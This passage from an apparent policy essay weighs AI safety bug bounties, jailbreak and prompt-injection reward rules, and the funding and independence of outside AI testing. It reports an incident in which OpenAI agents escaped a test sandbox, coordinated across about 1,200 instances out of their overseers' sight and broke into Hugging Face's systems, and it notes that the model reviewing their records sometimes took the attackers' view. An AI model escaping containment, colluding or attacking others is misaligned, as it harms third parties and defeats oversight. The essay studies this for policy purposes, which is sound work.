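Maillart and colleagues describe a different scheme, by Ozment, in which the reward for the first report starts low and rises steadily. Testers can wait for a higher reward, but they risk losing it to a faster rival. The developer therefore doesn't have to guess the right reward in advance. This seems a bad idea for a dangerous jailbreak, because it pays people to delay reporting a working attack while the product is in use.

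Secrecy agreements make bounties less valuable to researchers by preventing them from publishing their work. If a paper about a successful attack would be worth $20,000 to a researcher's career, losing the right to publish reduces the total value of a $25,000 bounty from $45,000 to $25,000. Researchers who find nothing also lose, since they can't publish an account of what they tried. Developers can reasonably reply that nobody should publish a method for getting an AI system to help with a pathogen.

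Developers could publish the number of reports they receive, the amounts they pay and their reasons for rejecting some reports. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed. Without these examples, testers who can't tell how strictly a developer applies its rules may assume they are less likely to be paid and go elsewhere.

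If the developer accepts only five of the twenty identical testers, each one's expected earnings rise from $800 to $1,130, but the chance that anyone succeeds falls from 64% to 23%. Vetting makes sense if the developer can pick the best five, or if letting in the other fifteen would be dangerous. Google's experience suggests that a few people matter a great deal, but a developer may not be able to recognise them from an application. The productive newcomers Google attracted had not transferred from its other programmes. The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes a trial environment without sensitive information, where people with no track record could demonstrate their methods before joining a private bounty.

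### A fault that works once in a hundred tries

According to the Forum post, OpenAI's rule that a prompt injection must work at least half the time is far too strict. This criticism is strong for attacks that are easy to repeat. Suppose an instruction hidden on a web page hijacks 1% of the agents that visit. If 300 agents read the page, there is about a 95% chance that it hijacks at least one (1 − 0.99^300), and on average it hijacks three.

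OpenAI has a reason to want reliable attacks, because a language model's behaviour varies between runs and engineers may be unable to reproduce a single bad result. Repairs to rare faults are also harder to check. If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in a row after a repair are good evidence that the repair helped. If it worked once in a hundred times, the developer needs about 300 failures in a row for similar evidence. But software can run those trials without an engineer watching, so the extra testing doesn't justify ignoring every fault below 50%.

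OpenAI may not apply the threshold as strictly as its announcement implies. Under its more detailed rules, which the post quotes, "partial or probabilistic exploits" qualify if they have a serious effect and the researcher can show that they weren't flukes. OpenAI could make this clearer by asking for a success rate over a stated number of trials and paying according to both the rate and the harm.

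The post also suggests considering payment for even a single success, because a terrorist group needs only one useful answer about a weapon. This makes sense for dangerous information, which the group can keep and reuse, but less sense for an agent's isolated mistake that nobody can trigger on purpose.

### Harms that bounties seldom reach

To earn a bounty, an outside tester has to find a fault in a reasonable time, and a judge has to be able to confirm it. Harms that develop slowly don't meet the first condition. To find out whether a companion chatbot makes lonely people more isolated over a year, for example, researchers have to follow users for that year and compare them with similar people who don't use it.

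Bounties are also a poor fit for diffuse harms. Suppose a chatbot gives slightly worse financial advice in Polish than in English, and this costs a million people $5 each. The total loss is $5 million, but no single conversation looks alarming. A researcher might need hundreds of paired questions to show the difference, and a $250 payment wouldn't cover the work.

Other faults have no clear test. People disagree about when a chatbot is being encouraging and when it is flattering a user into a bad decision. If a developer writes a precise rule, entrants can satisfy its wording without finding anything that matters. Delaney considers having a panel of experts judge entries instead, but notes that this takes more of the judges' time and that entrants may learn to produce what the judges like. He also thinks public prizes are a poor fit for sensitive subjects, which rules out some of the most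 serious faults.

A commenter on Delaney's post proposes a more ambitious way to reward work whose value becomes clear only later. Juries would look back at each of ten years on ten occasions, and each time award $10 million to whoever had done most to make that year go well. The scheme would cost $1 billion. It could reward someone who had noticed a slowly developing harm early, but a researcher who needs a salary now can't rely on a jury that may not meet for years.

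Bounties on released products also miss misbehaviour inside a company before release. An outsider can't report that an unreleased model deceived the engineers testing it, because she has no access to the model or its records. Employees may know, but they would risk their jobs by saying so. The Forum post mentions a proposal to offer large rewards for exposing serious risks that a company has kept private. These would be whistleblower rewards more than bounties. They could bring out facts that no outside tester can find, but a charity offering them might be paying employees to break their contracts.

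### Other ways to pay

A developer could instead pay the twenty testers in the example by the hour, which would cost $200,000 and give the same 64% chance of finding a jailbreak. The break-even bounty of $312,000 would also cost $200,000 on average, because the developer would pay it only 64% of the time. A bounty is cheaper only to the extent that people are willing to search at a loss.

Hourly pay also lets testers share notes, follow up something odd that is outside the bounty's scope, and write a careful record of what didn't work. But the developer has to choose the testers in advance and can't easily tell a thorough search from a lazy one. The developer could instead pay half the usual hourly rate and add a reward for success. The testers would then break even with a reward of about $156,000 and would still have a reason to try hard.

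A retainer pays someone a regular amount to be available. It suits a developer that releases new models often and wants testers who already know its products. But the HackerOne data suggest that people run out of new ideas about a particular product, and Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers over trying harder to keep successful ones. A developer using retainers should therefore replace some of its testers from time to time, or at least bring in new people for a major release.

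Research grants are the best of these for slow and diffuse harms, because they can pay for a year of data collection even if researchers find nothing wrong. A grant can't give researchers access to an unreleased model, so they also need an agreement with its developer. Delaney suggests combining grants with prizes, so that people who can't afford to work unpaid can still compete.

He also thinks prizes financially benefit donors whose investments are growing quickly, because the donors keep the money until somebody succeeds. A commenter replies that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher does. If both expect to double their money in a year, £1 million now is worth as much to the researcher as £2 million next year.

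### AI agents as bounty hunters

All these calculations change if an AI agent can search for flaws for a few dollars. With funding from Open Philanthropy, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested this for ordinary software flaws in *BountyBench*. They rebuilt 25 open-source systems containing 40 flaws that had earned people bounties of $10 to $30,485, and gave each agent up to three attempts at each task.

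In the hardest task, the agent had to find a flaw without hints and write a program that exploited it. One of the systems, an AI developer platform called Lunary, had a flaw that let one user delete another's project. To get credit, an agent's attack normally had to work on the flawed version and fail on a repaired one, which showed that the agent had found that particular flaw. In another task, the agent received a description of the flaw and had to repair it without breaking the rest of the software.

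| Agent | Flaws found | Value of flaws found | Cost of model use | Flaws repaired | Value of repairs | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex with o3 | 12.5% | $3,720 | $123 | 90% | $14,152 | $45 |
| OpenAI Codex with o4-mini | 5% | $2,400 | $70 | 90% | $14,422 | $21 |
| Claude Code | 5% | $1,350 | $185 | 87.5% | $13,862 | $82 |

The best agent at finding flaws earned about $30 for every dollar spent on model use. A real bounty hunter would earn a lower return, because she wouldn't know in advance that a system contained a flaw worth money, and she would have to set up the software and deal with the company. None of the agents found the most valuable flaw. The study's headline totals for all eight agents were $9,700 for finding flaws and $69,508 for repairing them, but these totals include the same bounty once for each agent that earned it.

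Those agents used models from 2025, and later systems appear to do much better. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) describes a system that coordinates several agents. It followed the official scoring of BountyBench and other security benchmarks, and reports significantly better results than rival systems running on the same models. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system detected 44 of 46 BountyBench flaws (96%). That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier results, because findings only had to match known flaws, and no attack had to pass BountyBench's test. The system also learns from public reports of past flaws, which may give it an advantage on a benchmark made from such reports. But it found new flaws too, including several that would let attackers take over systems used to train and run AI models.

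Searching for bugs is now cheap. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a separate test of finding and repairing security bugs, lists costs of $1.34 to $5.11 per task for the top three models in November. At $5 a search, a $250 reward covers the cost even if the chance of success is only 2%. If everyone with that chance submits whatever the agent produces, only one in 50 reports will be valid. At an illustrative $50 of an expert's time per report, the developer spends $2,500 on triage to award $250. This problem led curl to stop paying for reports. Cutting the reward to $100 would deter the searches least likely to succeed, but it would also deter the professionals who responded to Google's higher rewards.

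Developers can ask for proof that a computer can check. Antiproof does this by running each attack in a realistic copy of the target and confirming that the attacker gained something, such as access to a file. Someone still has to deal with each report, even when it includes a working attack. The system produced 510 such proofs across 50 widely used programs, but Shakevsky and colleagues had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure.

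Cheap agents should also change what a bounty pays for. A developer that has already run an agent for $5 has little reason to pay an outsider $250 for faults found with the same agent, and can save the money for faults that agents miss.

Automatic checks could work for prompt injection, since a test can show whether a private document reached a stranger's account. They are less reliable for jailbreaks about biology, which need an expert's judgement. A developer could have a language model reject the obviously useless answers and send the rest to a biologist, but the developer would have to check a sample of the rejected answers in case some were real jailbreaks.

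## How independent is testing paid for by developers and their investors?

A developer that lets outsiders examine its systems usually decides what they may see and publish, even if it pays them nothing. The inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's own agents is a useful case because the investigators published the terms on which they worked.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had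 meant to keep them apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR and Redwood Research both published the same outside report on the AI attack on Hugging Face, written by one team. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, who joined the inquiry as a METR contractor. By late November METR listed him among its own staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes separate reports by two independent research firms, but the two publications can't confirm each other because their text is the same.

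OpenAI did not pay the investigators. METR relies on donations from sources including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It also receives money from the UK AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Redwood depends much more on one donor, Coefficient Giving, which gave it $36 million in November 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). This grant may be part of the more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient Giving reports, so the two figures should not be added. Open Philanthropy made an earlier grant of $10.7 million over 18 months.

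OpenAI did give the investigators free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. They used it to have agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and pick out passages for the investigators to check. Most of the records were far too long for three people to read in six days.

A donor could have covered the $400,000, which is about 1% of Redwood's $36 million grant. The choice of model is a bigger problem than the money, because some of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. They never caught it lying but could not rule that out. Another company's model would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would probably have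 been reluctant to let the records leave its systems.

OpenAI also controlled most of the access. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked for, about whether the design of the test contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. These omissions bear most directly on whether the behaviour could happen again. METR had argued in July that outside researchers should investigate the causes in training, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

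The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down and closed even to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 records from a broader search, including some they already had.

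They then tested whether OpenAI had left anything out. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good way to check a selection made by the company under investigation, but it only works if the list of messages is complete, and OpenAI supplied that list too.

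OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication, and in return it agreed at the outset that the team could describe the terms of its work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them to appear word for word. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI made no other cuts that mattered to the conclusions, except where noted. The team could have changed that statement if OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important.

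The investigators explain in a footnote that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and knew a harsh report might discourage them. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

The report is still worth taking seriously, because it contains a great deal that embarrasses OpenAI and the team explains its methods and their weaknesses at length. It provides good evidence about what the agents did but almost none about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

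### A few donors, with shares in AI companies

Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include AI, global health and farm animals (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of this came from donors other than herself and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, so the couple supplied up to four-fifths of the total.

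Coefficient Giving supports several of the organisations that measure AI systems. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists five gifts from it between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling about $34.6 million. The latest, for $22.7 million, is almost exactly a third of the three-year renewal, so it is probably the first instalment.

Some of the largest donors have also invested in the companies being tested. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round. METR receives money through Tallinn's and Schmidt's philanthropies, so when it investigated OpenAI, some of its funding came from people who had invested in OpenAI's main rival. Those donors may have had a reason to welcome a damaging report, while METR's need for future access gave it a reason to be gentle, and there is no reason to think these pressures cancel out.

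The link may soon become much stronger. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies it scrutinises. The figure usually cited with this claim is $40 billion a year in donations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion, which Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger rounded up in his interview with Smith.

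The $40 billion would be for American philanthropy as a whole, and most of it would probably go to causes unrelated to AI safety. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and Berger says he has "basically no idea" how much of the new wealth it will receive.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. Sam Altman said in September that its listing had slipped to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) puts it in the first half of that year.

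Little of Anthropic's wealth has reached charities yet. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are also voluntary and revocable, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's IPO Reveals $156 Billion Philanthropic Plan Tied to Effective Altruism*. That article is a repost and a weaker source than the company's filing.

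METR does not accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than the position its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from such employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

The stricter rule may still allow some of the money to reach METR. METR also receives grants from pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy, which HeadTopics names among the likely beneficiaries of Anthropic's wealth. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a pooled fund and the fund's managers then choose METR, the engineer has not directed the gift to METR. This arrangement protects METR from pressure by any single employee, but METR would still know that its funders as a group would be poorer if Anthropic's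 shares fell.

### Would a tester go easy on a company?

The usual worry about paid testing is that testers will produce the results their clients want. METR refuses payment to avoid this. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as in older industries, and relies on a conflict-of-interest policy to keep them honest.

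The difference between charging developers and relying on donations is smaller than it looks, because either way a testing group needs access to developers' systems. Suppose that two groups each work with four developers. One charges each developer $1 million a year, and the other relies on donations. If a harsh report leads a developer to cut ties, the first group loses a quarter of its income. The second loses no income, but it can no longer examine a quarter of the systems it tests, and its donors may doubt the value of their donations. METR's footnote shows that an unpaid group can feel this pressure too.

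Free model use adds to the dependence. METR describes the free tokens it receives from companies as significant (tokens are the word fragments by which developers charge for model use). It uses them in its research and engineering as well as in its tests of those companies. If a company withdrew them, METR's costs would rise, an effect similar to losing a grant.

A funder can also gain access to the test itself, which is less visible than a favourable result. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of its questions and answers. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions learned of OpenAI's role only after the company announced a record score on the benchmark in December 2024. Epoch AI accepted that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused its access, but outsiders could not know how far to trust the score without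 knowing who had paid for the test. Disclosure is the easiest protection against this, and it is much better in the Hugging Face report.

There is not enough evidence to say whether developer-funded AI tests are systematically too lenient. Finding out would require giving paid and unpaid testers the same access to the same model and comparing their reports. Access is again the obstacle, because the developer would have to agree to the comparison.

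### Who picks the questions?

Donors can bias a field without influencing any results, by funding some questions and not others. Open Philanthropy admitted that its 2025 list of research topics favoured areas its own staff knew. A researcher who wants to test whether chatbots give worse advice in Polish, for example, can do so only if somebody funds the study.

Berger defends this freedom to choose. He told Smith that philanthropy should fund causes that have a strong ethical argument but neither majority support from voters nor a market, and AI safety was such a cause ten years ago. Coefficient Giving's early interest in it, which seemed eccentric then, now looks far-sighted. If public opinion had determined what was funded, Redwood might not have existed for anyone to call in July 2026.

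The argument is weaker now that AI safety has become a large public question. A donor who funds an ignored problem adds to the range of views, but one who pays for most of the experts on a prominent problem may narrow it. Berger also says that people trained at these organisations could later work for regulators. That would help governments, which have struggled to keep such staff, but they would be drawing on experts whom a few donors had selected. In July 2026 the magazine Asterisk held a debate between Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* covers what the coming wealth means for democracy and whether anyone can absorb it as fast as it arrives.

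More donors would help only if they disagreed with one another. Ten Anthropic employees who have read the same books and take advice from the same grantmakers may add very little variety. Government funding is more likely to add variety because governments have different priorities. In this respect, METR's mix of foundations, wealthy individuals and public bodies is better than Redwood's reliance on one funder.

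Companies also set testers' agendas, and in the Hugging Face case this mattered more than anything the donors did. The scope METR had agreed with OpenAI excluded the question of how OpenAI's training had produced the behaviour. No donor stopped METR from asking it.

### Charity paying a company's bill

OpenAI's agents caused the incident, yet donors had to pay the outside investigators' salaries because METR refuses to take company money. This rule protects METR's independence, but it also means that a company worth about a trillion dollars gets skilled work in exchange for some computing.

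Berger defended the funding by telling Smith that infrastructure such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He runs Coefficient Giving, which funded Redwood, so he has a reason to think so, but he is probably right about the past. When Coefficient Giving began supporting Redwood in 2021, no law required outside testing and AI companies were not buying much of it.

The defence is less convincing for ordinary pre-release tests now that developers hire outside assessors themselves. It is more convincing for investigations that a company doesn't want, because that company should not choose and pay the investigator. Donors could reasonably concentrate on those investigations. METR has since announced new funding for a range of projects, including investigations of AI incidents.

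Charitable money can also be available before anyone knows an investigation will be needed. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on site that evening. A group without reserves might have had to spend August applying for a grant before it could start.

### When a donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, began making grants in February 2022 and quickly became one of the largest funders of AI safety. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. Groups that had already been paid had to worry that the bankruptcy administrators would ask for the money back. The effective altruism movement, to which Bankman-Fried belonged, was still dealing with the collapse nearly four years later, according to Semafor's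 *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026).

FTX collapsed because of fraud, and there is no sign of anything similar behind the new AI fortunes. But even without fraud, a fortune held mostly in one company's shares can shrink quickly. In September OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered the target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes. The OpenAI Foundation's stake is worth about 11% less at the lower valuation. If Anthropic's shares halved in value, its founders' pledges would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion, even if every founder honored them.

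A fall in AI shares would affect many safety donors at once, so a group with five donors might see all five cut back. This would matter less if the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, since there would be less need for testing. But if they fell because a model had caused a disaster, independent investigators would be most in demand just as their funders became poorer.

Reserves and a broad mix of donors give a group time to adjust if it loses funding. The table shows a testing organisation that spends $10 million a year and has $5 million saved. If its largest donor stops giving and nobody replaces the money, the organisation has to cover the shortfall from its reserve.

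| Largest donor's share of the budget | Yearly gap if that donor leaves | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $8 million | 7.5 months |
| 40% | $4 million | 15 months |
| 20% | $2 million | 30 months |

An organisation that lost a donor supplying 80% of its budget would probably have to start dismissing people within weeks. A donor who wants to give most of a group's budget can reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, which also makes it harder to punish the group for an unwelcome finding. FTX's grantees would have been safer if they had already received the money they were promised, though they might still have had to repay it.

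### Who pays, who chooses and who sees the result

Microsoft has tried to limit its influence by giving unrestricted grants to 18 university laboratories through its External Red Team Alliance. A laboratory with an unrestricted grant can spend the money on research the company did not request, and the company cannot withhold the rest if it dislikes the first results. This protects the laboratory well from pressure during the grant, but a laboratory that hopes for a renewal still has a reason to stay on good terms with Microsoft. Long grants with a fixed end date, or letting someone else decide on renewals, would weaken that reason.

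Other proposals would take the choice of tester away from the developer. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations, which would connect companies that need tests with groups that carry them out. If the clearinghouse also assigned the testers, a group could publish a harsh report about one company without losing its next job.

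A fund for independent assessments could do something similar with the money. If five developers, each with annual revenue of $20 billion, paid a levy of 0.05%, each would contribute $10 million and the fund would have $50 million a year. That is 125 times the $400,000 of model use in METR's inquiry. The companies would pay for scrutiny of their products, as critics of charitable funding want, and none could stop paying because of a particular report. A voluntary fund would be much weaker, because a company could leave after a bad result and each would prefer the others to pay.

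There is good evidence from pollution control that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can change what they report. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, a randomly chosen group of factories was instead assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

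The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, who paid them and how their work was rechecked all at once, so it cannot show that changing who paid would have been enough. A smokestack reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is safe. Still, the experiment is much better evidence than anything available for AI, and it suggests that a testing fund should pay a second team to repeat some tests.

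The table sets out the main arrangements in their simplest form.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | Donors, with credits from OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | The public, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Assessor hired by a developer | The developer | The developer | Whoever the contract allows |
| Unrestricted grants | The developer | The developer picks laboratories, which pick their own projects | Mostly up to the laboratory |
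| Clearinghouse that assigns testers | Developers, donors or government | The clearinghouse | Set by its rules |
| Fund supported by a levy | All developers | The fund | Set by its rules |

None of these arrangements gives a tester a right to enter a company. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is mainly about this problem. It defines an audit as a third party's rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. It ranks audits at four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited look at particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if a company tries to deceive its auditors. METR's six days of work on records that OpenAI supplied was much closer to the bottom of that scale than to the top. The scale is useful because it would stop a company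 from using the same word for a short visit and a year of close inspection.

Laws can create demand for audits and set standards for auditors. California's legislature passed SB 813 at the end of August 2026. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the bill requires a state agency by 1 January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models. Certification should keep out incompetent testers, but it does not by itself make the competent ones independent. If developers choose and pay their testers, certified organisations still have a reason to become known as easy to work with. The same risk applies to audits under Illinois's SB 315 if developers hire their own auditors.

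A state could reduce that risk by choosing which certified organisation tests each company, or by limiting how many years in a row an organisation may test the same company. The European Union has gone further towards public control of expertise by appointing 60 independent experts in June 2026. Public money also has risks, since a government that wants its AI industry to succeed may not welcome bad news about it.

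Even if audits were compulsory, donors could still usefully pay for a second team to repeat some of the official tests, and for investigators who are free to look into the auditors.
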